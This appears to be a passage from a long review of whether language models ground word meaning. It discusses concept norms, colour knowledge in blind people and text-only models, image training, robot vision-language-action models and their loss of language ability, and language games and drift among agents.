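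The same models did much better when Chlapanis and colleagues asked them directly to rate how strongly they related 751 nouns to things like colour, emotion or morality. The best model reached 0.76, against a human ceiling of about 0.87, and larger models did better. On the 93 words that appeared in both tests, models reached 78% of the human ceiling in the ratings but only 32% in the lists.

This suggests that the models have information they do not use when they answer freely. Chlapanis and colleagues found further signs of this information inside two small Gemma 3 models from Google, using sparse autoencoders, which break down a network's activity into separate features. Some features correlated with human ratings at 0.6 to 0.8. When the team strengthened a feature related to social content, the share of social answers rose by 14.7 percentage points.

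"Grounding gap" may therefore be too strong a name for the result. What a model lists also depends on how its developers taught it to answer. Chlapanis and colleagues found that models were moderately closer to people before this later training, although the gap was still large.

Research on fiction has found a similar pattern. *The Zero Body Problem* (Hicke, Hamilton and Mimno, 2025) compared stories written by people and by 19 models from the same 1,000 prompts. All the models differed from people in how much sensory language they used. Google's Gemini models used more on most measures, while most models from four other families used less. The average differences were small. The paper also examined a public dataset, collected for training chatbots, in which people had chosen between pairs of model answers. The rejected answers contained more visual language than the preferred ones. A model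 trained on such choices may learn to write less about how things look, regardless of what it has learned about them.

### Colour words without sight

People born blind also learn colour words without seeing colours. The philosopher John Locke thought that a blind person told that marigolds are yellow might take "yellow" for a texture. Later research has found that blind people know much more about colour than this. *Consensus Paper*, a review of research on abstract concepts, reports that they know red is closer to orange than to green. *Learning about color from language* (Liu, van Paridon and Lupyan, 2025) notes that many people born blind associate colours with adjectives much as sighted people do, such as red with "hot". Researchers at Johns Hopkins University found that people born blind understand why two bananas are likely to be the same colour (National Eye Institute, 2021).

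Blind people judge the similarity of words such as "sparkle" and "glimpse" almost exactly as sighted people do. *Early Production of Imperceptible Words by Infants and Toddlers* adds that blind adults do not seem to treat such words as merely abstract. Their brains respond differently to "rainbow", which they cannot perceive, than to the abstract word "freedom" or to "rain", which they can perceive.

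Blind people's knowledge of how particular things look is less complete. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes a study in which blind and sighted people agreed that elephants are larger than bears, but only sighted people judged bears to be larger than cows. In another study, most blind participants could name the colours of fruits and vegetables but did not use colour when sorting them. Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019) argued in *Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals' acquisition* that the way sighted people talk does not help blind people learn the typical colours of animals. One possible reason is that people seldom mention a colour that everyone present can see or already knows.

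In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) found that the distances between colour words in text-only models partly match the distances between colours in human perception. Even simple counts of neighbouring words produced some correspondence, though language models matched human perception more closely. The match was better for warm colours than for cool ones.

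In *Color Metaphors, Language Models, and Embodied Minds*, Ethan Nadler reports that language models gave repeatable colour associations but often failed when they had to explain or reverse their choices. A comparison of distances would not reveal this limit. In people, experience of working with colour made associations richer.

Evidence from blind people and from text-only models can support the same conclusion, that language conveys a good deal about colour, but neither can stand in for the other. Blind people also have touch, hearing and a lifetime of moving around among objects, while models have sources that hardly anyone learns from in conversation. *Large Language Models estimate fine-grained human color-concept associations* (2024) points out that web pages contain code specifying the exact colours on the screen, right next to text about the things shown. A text-only model can therefore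 use a written colour code, which records a colour that software has already measured, to learn that a particular shade goes with a page about bananas.

### Adding images to a text model

To find out what images contribute, researchers need to compare models that differ only in whether they were trained on images. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge*, came closer to this than Xu and colleagues did. They tested 30 models, including several vision-language models built directly on a text model. The tests used only text, so images could help a model only through what it had learned from them in training.

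The main test had 1,400 multiple-choice questions. The 1,000 visual ones covered colours, shapes, written symbols and the human body. The rest were about sound, touch, taste and smell. One question asked which of four fruits has the roughest skin, and another whether the elbows are above or below the hips when someone stands with their hands behind their back. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four text models, each followed by the version with images.

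| | All questions | Visual | Other senses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 38.3 → 41.6 | 32.6 → 35.3 | 52.4 → 57.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 43.0 → 45.6 | 31.4 → 35.9 | 71.9 → 70.0 |
| Qwen2-7B | 49.4 → 51.0 | 39.9 → 41.7 | 73.1 → 74.3 |
| Qwen2-72B | 62.3 → 63.9 | 52.8 → 54.5 | 86.3 → 87.5 |
| People | 86.0 | 85.2 | 88.0 |

The average gain was 2.3 points, which Yang and colleagues describe as no clear advantage. That is a fair practical judgment, but a small real effect is plausible because all four models improved, and they improved more on visual questions (2.7 points) than on the others (1.4 points).

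The size of the difference also depends on which text model is used for comparison. The image version of Qwen2-7B had received extra training in following instructions, while the text version in the table had not. A text version with such training got only 35.8% of the visual questions right. Compared with this version, the model with images was 5.9 points better on visual questions and 3.6 points worse on the rest. Training on images may have improved answers to visual questions and worsened answers to the others, but developers also change the text training when they add images, and comparing finished models cannot separate the two effects.

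Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest overall score of any model, at 69%, compared with 86% for people. It may have had a slight advantage or disadvantage because Yang and colleagues had used it to suggest questions, which human annotators then filtered and revised. Qwen-Max, tested as a text-only model, scored within half a point of it overall and had the highest score on visual questions, at 61%.

The gap between models and people had little to do with which senses a model lacked. Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly answered 92% of the questions about sound, touch, taste and smell, and people answered 88%. These questions mostly involve comparing familiar things, which many writers have described. The visual questions often require imagining a change that nobody has written about. For example, if someone cuts the number 3 in half horizontally, the opening of the lower half faces left. No model got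 this right on its first attempt, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered that it faces up.

Yang and colleagues also trained GPT-4o-mini on part of the question set. Its score on the remaining questions rose from 58% to 79%, a much larger gain than any of the four models got from images. On the three groups of questions that involve shapes and positions, it averaged 67%, compared with 91% for people. The same kind of training did not significantly improve the Qwen2 models' scores.

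### Why images help in some studies and not in others

Even models with the same starting point can give opposite results. In another test, Yang and colleagues checked whether a model's vector for a word such as "small" was closer to "little" than to "big". BERT, a text-only model from 2018, was right for 72% of the words, the best result of any model. VisualBERT, a version also trained on images, was right for 64%.

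In *The Curious Case of Visual Grounding*, Sauter, Zuidema and de Heer Kloots (2025) tested a different version of BERT trained with images. They measured how well words formed groups such as vegetables, vehicles or emotions. A score near 1 means that words are much closer to their own group than to others, and a score near 0 means that the groups overlap. Training with images raised BERT's best score from 0.52 to 0.62 for concrete words and from 0.34 to 0.42 for abstract ones.

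The two findings are compatible. Photographs and captions may help a model group carrots with cabbages but do little to help it separate "dry" from "wet", which people use in very similar sentences. The pictures are less likely to explain the gain for abstract words, since photographs of everyday scenes rarely show fairness or honesty. The additional training on captions may have contributed to that gain.

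Sauter and colleagues also tested models that learn from recorded speech. The image version started from the same speech model as the version without images, then learned to match spoken descriptions to photographs. After this training, the model represented recordings of the same word much more similarly, even relative to recordings of similar-sounding words. But synonyms did not move closer together, and the groups became less distinct, with the best score falling from 0.50 to 0.21 for concrete words and from 0.54 to 0.14 for abstract ones. The model had become better at recognising spoken words but not at representing their meanings.

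Sauter and colleagues conclude that current methods of adding images can make groups of related words more distinct only if the model already represents meaning clearly. This fits their results, although they tested only one pair of speech models and one pair of text models. A model that has to match "a dog on a beach" to a photograph benefits from telling "dog" apart from "fog", but may not need to represent dogs as similar to cats.

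An average over all words can also hide differences between concrete and abstract ones. In 2021, Sandro Pezzelle and colleagues found that learning from images brought models' similarity judgements closer to people's for concrete words but hardly for abstract ones. Chlapanis and colleagues' main comparisons of lists covered only abstract words, and models that could handle images did not close the gap with people on those words either.

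Another explanation concerns the training material. If a caption states what a reader could have guessed, the model can learn to predict it without using the picture. Lee and Hwang (2026), in *Focusing Where Vision Matters*, developed a way to measure this. They calculate how surprising the correct answer is to a model, first with a blurred picture and then with a clear one:

visual information gain = loss with the blurred picture − loss with the clear picture

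The loss is the average of −log p over the words (more exactly, pieces of words) in the answer, where p is the probability the model gives each one. In one example, the answer is "A white cat sitting on the floor next to his bowl." The gain was 0.92 with a photograph of a white cat, 0.41 with one of a cat of another colour, and −0.52 with one of a dog. The last gain is negative because the picture made the answer less likely.

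The gain also varies from word to word. In the training data of LLaVA-1.5, a vision-language model, it was 3.59 for "white", 5.73 for "flying" and 0.03 for "the". A gain of 3.59 means the picture made "white" about 36 times as probable. Ordinary training gives all these words the same weight, and some questions in the data can be answered from common sense. When Lee and Hwang trained the model only on the examples and words with the highest gains, it relied more on the pictures and did better on visual tasks, with much less training data.

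This helps to explain why adding millions of captioned pictures may change a model's knowledge of words so little. Pictures matter most for words that describe colours, positions and states, but these words make up only part of a caption. Lee and Hwang's tasks included pictures, so their results do not show whether selective training would also help with questions in text alone.

How much a model learns from images also depends on how much text it has already trained on. Xu and colleagues mention an estimate that GPT-3's training text would take a person 20,000 years to read. That text probably describes the skin of a pineapple many times, so a photograph adds little. Pictures could be much more valuable to a learner with as little language as a small child.

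Wai Keen Vong and colleagues at New York University tested such a learner in 2024. They trained a small neural network on 61 hours of video from a camera that one child had worn at intervals between the ages of 6 and 25 months, together with transcripts of what people said to the child. The network learned to give similar vectors to an utterance and video frames from the same moment, and different vectors to an utterance and frames from different moments. In a test of 22 words, it picked the matching picture out of four 62% of the time, compared with 25% by guessing. When the pictures showed objects from outside the child's home on plain backgrounds, it was right 35% of the time.

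This is good evidence that a learner can connect some common nouns with objects just from their occurring together, without anyone correcting its mistakes. It does not show that the pictures improved the network's language ability beyond that. The child's parents also made the learning easier, because they tended to talk about what the child was looking at or holding. Steels's robots needed the same kind of shared attention.

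The BabyLM Challenge comes closer to testing whether images improve language learning itself. In this yearly competition, researchers train models on no more than 100 million words, roughly as many as a child hears before adolescence. In 2024, the organisers provided a dataset in which half the words came with images. No entry in that part of the competition beat the organisers' baseline models. This disappointing result may reflect the available methods as much as the value of images. Captions are also a poor substitute for what parents say to a child, because the child can reach for the object and hear its name again.

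### What the models of late 2026 can see

Most of the models in these comparisons are long out of date. Chlapanis and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which now have successors too. Tests of the newest systems measure vision, but do not compare each system with a version trained without images.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, 58% of which include an image. In one, the model has to say how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. In another, it has to name the colour of the third letter in each word of a neon sign. The team kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models had got wrong.

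The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. People who answered one question from each group of four variants got 91% right, so the leading models were at least as accurate as an individual person. The models were less dependable over repeated tries. When a model had to answer all four variants correctly four times each, the five best averaged 86%, with GPT-6.2 Astra highest at 92%.

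Visual perception errors accounted for 73% of wrong answers. The most common were misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of all wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%). A language model classified the errors, but a second one produced almost the same share, 72%. The figure reflects the weaker models more than the best ones because it pools errors from all 18 models, and the five best produced only about 9% of all failed attempts. A large share of visual errors is also unsurprising because more than half the questions include an image.

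Other results are better evidence that models are particularly weak at vision. Across the questions the team had drafted, people did best on vision and worst on mathematics and step-by-step procedures, while the models did the opposite. When Kelly and colleagues reduced the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low, its score for consistent answers fell by 42 points on mathematics and procedures but by only 3 on vision. If a model misreads a picture, further reasoning in words may not correct the mistake.

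A harder test gave much lower scores. *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,876 visual questions that three people had each answered correctly, then removed those that were easy for models. The best of eight models, GPT-6 Astra, solved 66% within three tries, and no model got above 28% on counting. GPT-6 Astra had answered 97% of the questions in *Humanity's First Exam* correctly on a single try, so the scores depend heavily on which questions the researchers kept. The 66% figure does not measure the share of everyday visual tasks that a model can do.

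Neither benchmark directly tests word meaning. A model that counts eleven eggs in a tray of twelve may still use the word "egg" correctly. But Steels's definition of grounding requires an agent to recognise what a word applies to, and the models sometimes fail to do this for words like "behind", "left" and "twelve". They may be able to explain such a word well and still apply it incorrectly to a picture.

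## Does training on robot data improve a model's language?

Training on robot movements might teach a model something about "behind" that captions do not, because a robot that misjudges which cup is behind the bowl reaches for the wrong cup instead of just giving a wrong answer about a picture. Suglia and colleagues reviewed 50 datasets and 51 models and concluded that physical embodiment is essential for understanding the meaning of situations and events.

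*Vision-language-action models* start out as vision-language models, which are language models also trained on images, and are then trained to output robot movements. Researchers can therefore test the same model's language before and after it learns to control a robot.

### From an instruction to a movement

*Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026), a survey of 89 works, describes the usual design. The model receives images from one or more cameras, an instruction such as "put the carrot on the plate" and, for tasks that involve handling objects, readings of the robot's position. It outputs a short sequence of movements. Most models receive only current inputs, so they have no record of what happened a minute ago.

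A language model normally outputs tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Designers have found several ways to get movements out of it:

- *Movement tokens.* The designers divide each kind of movement into ranges and assign a token to each range. Suppose a gripper can move up to 10 centimetres left or right, in ranges of 1 centimetre. A move of 4.2 centimetres to the right falls into the 15th range, so the model learns to output the token for that range. Real systems use finer divisions, and many reuse the tokens that the language model was least likely to need for anything else.
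- *Plain words.* The model writes out the direction and distance as ordinary text, and software passes them on to the robot.
- *Flow matching.* An added part of the network outputs the numbers directly. In training, it sees a mixture of a recorded movement and random noise and has to predict the difference between the two. If the noise is −1 and the recorded movement is 4.2, the halfway mixture is 1.6 and the correct prediction is 5.2. To act, the network starts from new noise and follows its own predictions in small steps until it arrives at a movement. Kadam and Parsa call this the current default in leading systems.

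The text and images used in the first stage of training come from the internet. The robot data comes mostly from people who steer robots by remote control while a computer records the pictures, the instruction and the movements. There is far less robot data. The model π0, for example, learned from about 10,000 hours of recordings. Open X-Embodiment, a collection many academic groups use, contains more than a million recordings from 22 kinds of robot.

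In a language game, AIBO had no word for the ball until someone held one up and named it, whereas a vision-language-action model has been trained on many texts containing the word "ball" before anyone connects it to a robot. An agent in a language game also gets feedback on whether it has understood, while the model only learns to imitate what a person did after an instruction. Imitation alone does not meet Coelho Mollo and Millière's standard, which requires the outcome of an agent's actions to affect how it uses its words.

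Some newer methods come closer, including one called RECAP, described by Kadam and Parsa. It also trains on the robot's own attempts and on estimates of how much better or worse each action turned out than expected. The developers used it for folding laundry, making espresso and assembling boxes. On the hardest of these tasks, the robot got more than twice as much done in the same time and failed about half as often. Failures now change the network, but they mainly teach the robot to fold better, and the meaning of "fold" was settled long before this training.

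### What language training does for robots

Two Google systems from 2023 showed that a model's language ability can help a robot. PaLM-E fed sensor data into a language model with 562 billion parameters, which planned what a robot should do. RT-2, the first model called a "vision-language-action" model, output the movements themselves as text tokens. Kadam and Parsa report that training on both robot recordings and web data allowed RT-2 to generalise to new concepts.

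*Actions as Language* (Hancock, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports a test that required knowledge missing from the robot recordings used in training. A robot arm in a toy kitchen had to pick up the item above a picture of Ash Ketchum, a *Pokémon* character whom the model could recognize only from its earlier training. The model, VLM2VLA, which writes its movements in plain words, succeeded in 60% of 30 trials. It also often picked up a carrot when instructed in Spanish, Mandarin or Hindi, although the robot recordings had no instructions in these languages.

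OpenVLA, an older model, had no meaningful success with the Ash Ketchum task, but it started from a different model and used different training data. A second version of VLM2VLA is a much better control. Hancock and colleagues trained it on the same recordings and changed only how it wrote movements, replacing each digit with an unlikely token. It succeeded in 30% of trials, even though it answered questions about pictures roughly as well as the first version. A robot that knows who Ash Ketchum is apparently also has to use that knowledge to guide its movements, and writing the movements in plain words seems to help it do this.

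Other teams have varied the amount of image and text data used in robot training. In *Qwen-VLA* (2026), adding such data raised success from 51.1% to 56.0% on tasks in cluttered simulated kitchens but made little difference on simpler tests. According to Kadam and Parsa, web data helped π0.5, a successor to π0, mainly with objects missing from its robot data. The effect on overall success was not statistically significant. These experiments probably understate the value of language training, because even the versions without the extra data started from a model already trained on a great deal of language.

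Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics* (2025) describes how the general-purpose model Gemini 2.0 could control robots by writing code, without any training on robot movements. *Gemini Robotics 1.5*, the company's web page about a later Gemini Robotics model, reports how much of each task the robot completed on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. The robot scored 0.83 in familiar conditions, 0.76 with new instructions (including rewordings, typos and other languages) and 0.54 when it had to adapt its movements. New wording seems to have been less of a problem than new movements, though the tasks may not have been equally hard.

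*Gemini Robotics 1.5* (Gemini Robotics Team, 2025) describes a model that controls a robot and writes down its next step before acting. When a water bottle slipped from a humanoid's right hand and landed near its left, the next written step was to pick it up with the left hand. The team also paired this model with a second one, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which talks to the user, makes a plan and sends the first model instructions in ordinary language. On long tasks, the first model alone completed up to 44% of the work, while the pair often reached almost 80%. Replacing Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose model, raised the failure rate from 22% to 44.5%, mostly because of bad plans.

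So the model with the most training in movement was not the best at handling language. This is weak evidence against a benefit from robot data, since the movement model was also smaller. But Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics* describes the same division of labour between two models in Gemini Robotics 2, released in July 2026, and adds that users can redirect the robot in everyday language while it works. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, presents the newest version, dated 10 November 2026, as an advance in dexterity, reliability and safety.

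Rival systems include π0.7, Nvidia's GR00T N1.7 and Alibaba's Qwen-VLA. High scores for any of these models warrant some caution, because Kadam and Parsa also review evidence that some models with nearly perfect benchmark results fail after small changes to the scene. If the carrot is always in the same place, a robot can succeed while making little use of the word "carrot".

### What robot training does to language

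Training on robot data usually makes a model's language ability worse, often drastically. Hancock and colleagues tested several models before and after robot training. Aissi, Sigaud and colleagues (2026), in *Bring Back Language to Actions*, did the same for π0.5 and the related π0-FAST, both built from Google's PaliGemma. Yu, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *TwinBrainVLA*, trained Alibaba's Qwen3-VL on robot recordings. The table gives some of their results, with scores out of 100.

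| Model before → after | What the test asks about | Score | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma → π0-FAST | Photographs in general | 53.8 → 9.9 | Aissi and colleagues |
| PaliGemma → π0.5 | Photographs in general | 53.8 → 8.2 | Aissi and colleagues |
| Prismatic → OpenVLA | Text in photographs | 42.5 → 0 | Hancock and colleagues |
| Qwen3-VL → robot version | Whether an object is in a picture | 88.9 → 0.04 | Yu and colleagues |
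| Gemma 3 → VLM2VLA | Text in photographs | 68.9 → 64.9 | Hancock and colleagues |

When robot training makes a model worse at answering questions, researchers call it *catastrophic forgetting*. The training scores only the model's movements, so nothing stops it from changing parts of the network that the model needs for answering questions.

However, "forgetting" may be the wrong word for the lowest scores. Qwen3-VL was tested on yes-or-no questions, where even guessing would score far above zero, so it had most likely stopped giving usable answers. OpenVLA scored 0 on the English version of one multiple-choice test but 43 on the Chinese version, and a model that had lost the knowledge it needed should have done badly on both. Some of the damage is therefore probably to how a model answers, and these tests cannot separate that from damage to what it knows.

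But the models also got worse at talking about the kind of scene in which they had learned to act. Aissi and colleagues asked questions about robot scenes in three categories:

| | PaliGemma | π0-FAST | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State of an object | 44.4 | 15.5 | 8.8 |
| Position | 21.7 | 5.7 | 0 |
| Attributes | 32.4 | 3.8 | 0 |

If robot data improved a model's understanding of words like "open" or "behind", the improvement should have appeared here. The robot models moved objects to the right places in most trials, so they must have represented positions well enough to act on them, but they could not describe those positions in words.

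These comparisons are well controlled in one respect, because each compares a robot-trained model with the same model before that training. But they measure the combined effect of everything that changes in training, including a narrower range of pictures, less varied text and a new kind of output. To isolate the effect of movements, researchers could train another copy on the same pictures and instructions without the movements.

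### Keeping the language

The simplest precaution is to mix image questions into the robot training, but the evidence on whether this works is inconsistent. Yu and colleagues used equal amounts of both, and Qwen3-VL's scores still fell sharply. π0.5 had also trained on web data and did poorly, as shown above. But *Unified Embodied VLM Reasoning with Robotic Action via Autoregressive Discretized Pre-training* (2025) reports that a model kept its reasoning ability when the last stage of training included questions about robot scenes, and lost it when that stage contained only movements. The results may differ because those questions were close to the reasoning the team wanted to preserve, while Yu and colleagues tested general knowledge of pictures.

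Changing less of the network preserves the model's abilities more reliably. Hancock and colleagues used LoRA, which leaves the original weights (the numbers a network learns in training) unchanged and trains a small set of adjustments to them. VLM2VLA kept at least 85% of Gemma 3's score on almost every test. The version with unlikely tokens also kept most of its ability, so LoRA seems to matter more than the plain words. However, VLM2VLA typically needed about six seconds to produce each set of movements, and it could move the gripper but not rotate it.

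Yu and colleagues went further and kept a complete copy of the original model unchanged while a second copy, which could draw on the first at every layer, learned to control the robot. With a small Qwen2.5-VL model, this raised average success on four simulated tasks from 52.5% to 58.4%. Extra size alone does not explain the gain, because an ordinary model more than twice as large reached only 44.8%. Most of the gain came from stacking blocks, where success rose from 9.3% to 31.5%, while two of the other three tasks went slightly worse.

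Another method, knowledge insulation, lets the added movement network learn from the language model but blocks that network's training signal from reaching the language model. Freezing or shielding a language model preserves what it has learned, but a frozen model cannot learn from the robot data.

Aissi and colleagues instead repaired models after the damage. They subtracted PaliGemma's weights from those of the robot model, which gave the total change caused by robot training. They then split this change into many separate components and chose how much of each to keep:

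merged weights = original weights + Σ αₖ × componentₖ

Each α sets how much of a component to keep, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). Using the same α everywhere worked badly. With a value of 0.5, π0-FAST could no longer complete any of the robot tasks, and its score on general questions about photographs was still only 21.7. Adjusting each α separately for π0.5 raised that score from 8.2 to 48.7, close to PaliGemma's 53.8, while success on three sets of robot tasks stayed between 88% and 93%.

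This shows that one network can hold both abilities, but not that π0.5 still contained the lost language, because the method puts PaliGemma's weights back in. The merged model was still worse than PaliGemma at questions about robot scenes, scoring 32.3 on the state of objects compared with PaliGemma's 44.4. It may have had little chance to do better, since it learned its captions from PaliGemma and the training discouraged answers that differed from PaliGemma's.

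### Signs of improvement

VLM2VLA improved on three of its 12 tests. The largest gain was on MME, a broad test of questions about pictures, where its score rose from 1,182 to 1,392. It also did slightly better at reading charts. Robot practice with carrots and pans probably doesn't explain the better chart reading. The score fell from 50.6 to 43.3 on questions about photographs of real-world scenes, where such practice might have helped. The robot training also included descriptions of subtasks and movements that Gemini had written, which may have helped the model give answers in the expected form.

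Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 performed about as well as comparable models on a mix of tests that included science questions and programming. This is encouraging for anyone who wants a robot that can also hold a conversation. But it is weak evidence of how training for robotics affects a model, because the Gemini Robotics Team didn't test a copy without that training, and because the model only plans movements and doesn't produce them.

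The most direct evidence of a benefit for language comes from simulation. *Language Models Meet World Models* (2023) trained language models on the experiences of agents in simulated environments such as VirtualHome, a virtual household. The models learned about planning from agents that pursued goals, and about keeping track of where things were from agents that explored at random. They got better at these tasks and kept their general abilities.

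This gain came from data about actions, and the language model needed neither a body nor a camera. Writers seldom spell out what happens when someone puts a cup in a cupboard and closes the door, but a simulator can record it reliably. The models could learn from these records as they learn from other text. The result supports the idea that language models lack some knowledge of everyday actions, but it does not show that they need sensors and motors to acquire it.

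### Learning words and actions together

All these models knew human language before they learned to act. *Development of Compositionality and Generalization through Interactive Learning of Language and Action* (Vijayaraghavan, Queißer and colleagues, 2024) studies how language and action could develop together from limited experience. The network, built by Jun Tani's group in Okinawa, combines vision, language and the robot's sense of its own position. It constantly predicts what it will perceive next, learns from its errors, and acts to try to bring about the sensations it has predicted.

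The team tested whether such a network could understand combinations of verbs and nouns it had never practised. For example, a robot might learn "push red", "push blue" and "lift red", and then be asked to "lift blue". In simulations, the network became significantly better at new combinations when its training tasks were more varied, which suggests that variety matters as well as the amount of practice. The network had to connect each word with part of a movement or scene, whereas a large model might manage the words in such a test from text alone.

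*Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* examines how a robot could learn general rules and their exceptions from sparse input while choosing for itself what to explore. Such studies are closer to Steels's experiments than vision-language-action models are, because words and actions can shape each other from the start. They are less useful for testing whether action improves language, which would require comparison with a network that learned the same words without acting.

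### Simulated worlds and real bodies

A simulated agent can also act on words and see what happens. Suglia and colleagues consider physical embodiment essential, but they count a dataset as embodied if its agent can explore, perceive and act in its environment. Their list includes BabyAI, in which the agent moves around a simple grid, so by their classification an agent can be embodied without a physical body. More recent agents have much richer surroundings. For example, *SIMA 2* (Bolton, Lerchner and colleagues, 2025) presents a general-purpose agent for virtual worlds.

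Simulation is already a good substitute for real robots for some purposes, such as comparing models. The Gemini Robotics Team ran more than 90% of its test episodes in simulation while developing version 1.5. After the team carefully matched the simulated scenes to the real ones, the models ranked in much the same order in both kinds of test. But those tests measured how well the models moved, which does not establish that a model would learn the same things about words from simulated and real experience. A model can learn "slippery" or "heavy" from a simulator only as well as the simulator reproduces friction and weight. To compare the effects on language, researchers would need to train one copy of a model on simulated experience and another on matching real experience, then give both the same text questions as a copy trained on neither.

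## Does grounded meaning carry over to open-ended dialogue?

Steels hoped that language games would lead to robots that could talk with an unprepared owner about whatever came up. For that, an agent has to carry what it learned in the games over to four new situations:

- objects it has never come across
- partners it has never practised with
- misunderstandings, which it has to notice and repair
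- topics that nobody present can see, such as last night's dinner

Agents trained in language games handle new objects better than other kinds of novelty. In the concept experiments with solids, wines and card transactions, they succeeded almost every time with items they had not met in training, even though, as Beuls and Van Eecke explain, they could not add words or adjust their concepts during the test. But the new items were of the same kinds as the old ones and came with the same measurements, and a word for wine with a certain sugar content would not help an agent describe a corkscrew.

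Talking with new partners is harder. A newcomer can learn a population's language by the same rules as everyone else, but Toquebiau and colleagues' newcomers needed thousands of games, more than any owner would have the patience to play. The learner that acquired English questions could in principle talk to strangers, but it only talked to one simulated tutor.

Repair in these games mostly means pointing to the topic or supplying the right answer. Neither agent can say "No, the taller one" or ask "Do you mean the one at the back?" AIBO did ask "Ball?", but only to check that it had heard the word correctly.

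The games fail most clearly on topics the agents cannot see. According to Beuls and Van Eecke, children rely less on their immediate surroundings as their language grows, which lets them talk about distant and abstract things. They argue that even a word like "eternity" rests on experience, such as boredom. None of the agents in their experiments learns to talk about such things, because every exchange is about the scene in front of both agents.

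Real conversation also moves from one activity to another without warning. In 2001, Steels planned to give each language game a monitor to check whether the game suited the situation, and to let the games compete for control of the robot. He thought even one game was very difficult to design, and most later experiments have used only one game at a time.

Beuls and Van Eecke wrote in 2024 that they would not claim agent simulations could match the results of language models in the near future. Other researchers have tried to combine the two approaches, either by applying language games to language models or by giving a robot a language model.

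### Training on invented languages

Agents in a game produce many messages, which can serve as training text for a language model. In *Linking Emergent and Natural Languages via Corpus Transfer* (2022), agents invented a language by playing games with images, without seeing any captions. A language model was trained first on their messages and then on one of ten human languages. For comparison, other models were trained first on Spanish or on sequences of matching brackets. Training on the agents' messages helped most when there was little text in the human language.

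*XferBench* (2024) ranks invented languages by how well they prepare a model in this way. Human languages worked best and random symbols worst, with most invented languages in between. Random symbols and two of the invented languages were worse than no preparation. Larger vocabularies and longer messages helped, but languages from games with richer images had no advantage.

The result for images suggests that the model learns patterns in the symbols rather than their meaning. The messages alone don't show which picture each one describes, so a model trained only on them cannot learn the connection. A code that works well for communication may even make poor training text. If agents describe random combinations of colours and shapes, with one word for each property, their messages will look like random sequences of words. Human sentences have much more internal structure for a model to learn.

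### Games played in English

Agents can also start with English and improve it by playing games, but a reward for winning does not require them to keep speaking English. *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (Lee, Cho and Kiela, 2019) turned translation into a game between agents that had first learned to produce natural language. When the reward depended only on success at the task, the agents' messages could quickly become very different from normal language.

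*Towards More Human-like AI Communication* (2023), a review of the field, distinguishes three kinds of *language drift*. In structural drift, the messages stop being well-formed English. In semantic drift, the words no longer fit what they describe. Pragmatic drift is harder to spot because the sentence may be grammatical and true, but a person would interpret it differently from the agents. Suppose two agents see many pairs of dogs and start saying "a dog on the grass" to mean the larger one. They will keep winning the game, but a person who hears the sentence can't tell which dog they mean.

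Researchers have tried several remedies:

- *Rewards for good English and for matching a picture.* Lee and colleagues found that the two together gave the best communication. The agents kept English syntax and learned to convey the intended meaning.
- *Learning across generations.* In *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (2020), new agents repeatedly learned from the messages of earlier ones. In a toy game about objects with several properties, the speaker kept much of the language it had started with.
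- *Choosing among ready-made sentences.* In *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (2020), a pretrained model proposed sentences and the game only taught the agent which one to pick. This method did best with human partners. It fails if none of the proposed sentences suits the situation.

Drift is the same process by which Steels's agents form a language. Two agents that adjust to each other will settle on whatever works between them, and if no person takes part, nothing keeps the result understandable to people. Successful communication between two copies of a system is therefore weak evidence that the system can talk to anyone else.

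### Short names for odd shapes

People adjust to each other too, but in a way their partner can follow. Steels gave the example of a wine glass that one person might call "the wine glass on the edge of the table" and another "the glass from which you just drank". To study how partners settle such differences, psychologists use tangrams, which are figures made of simple geometric shapes. The figures have no usual name, so one partner describes a figure and the other has to find it. "The one that looks like an amber-orange colored dinosaur" soon becomes "the dinosaur". Psychologists call this temporary agreement between two partners a *conceptual pact*.

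The task is close to a language game, and language models were slow to master it. In *Talk Less, Interact Better*, Hua and Artzi (2024) found that models that could process images often understood a partner's shortened descriptions but did not shorten their own. Heavy-handed instructions got only some models, such as GPT-4, to do so. *TRACE* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Zhao and Conwell in which pairs of people improved from 78% to 96% over six rounds, while none of the five leading models tested in pairs formed comparable conventions.

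Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) also tested mixed pairs in *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*. The partners took turns typing descriptions of ten human-like tangrams and choosing the tangram described. After each turn, they saw whether the choice was right. Each tangram appeared once in each of five blocks.

| | Correct choices (%), first to last block | Words per description |
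|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81 → 93 | 20 → 6 |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56 → 99 | 58 → 56 |
| A person and GPT-5 | 54 → 70 | about 30 at the end |

The two copies of GPT-5 clearly learned from their shared history, since they started badly and ended up more accurate than the people. But they kept writing long descriptions, mostly in terms of triangles and other shapes, whereas 68% of the descriptions people gave each other were comparisons such as "the ice skater".

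In a second experiment, Jones and colleagues told GPT-5 to use comparisons and to shorten its descriptions as the game went on. Its messages to people became as short as those people sent each other, and 59% of its partners took it for a human. Pairs of a person and GPT-5 were still less accurate than pairs of people and reused fewer of each other's words, so length was not the main obstacle. Jones and colleagues suspect that people and models interpret the figures differently. The model's lack of a body could be part of the reason, because people may recognise a posture from their own movements. Differences in vision or training could also contribute, and the experiment cannot separate these explanations.

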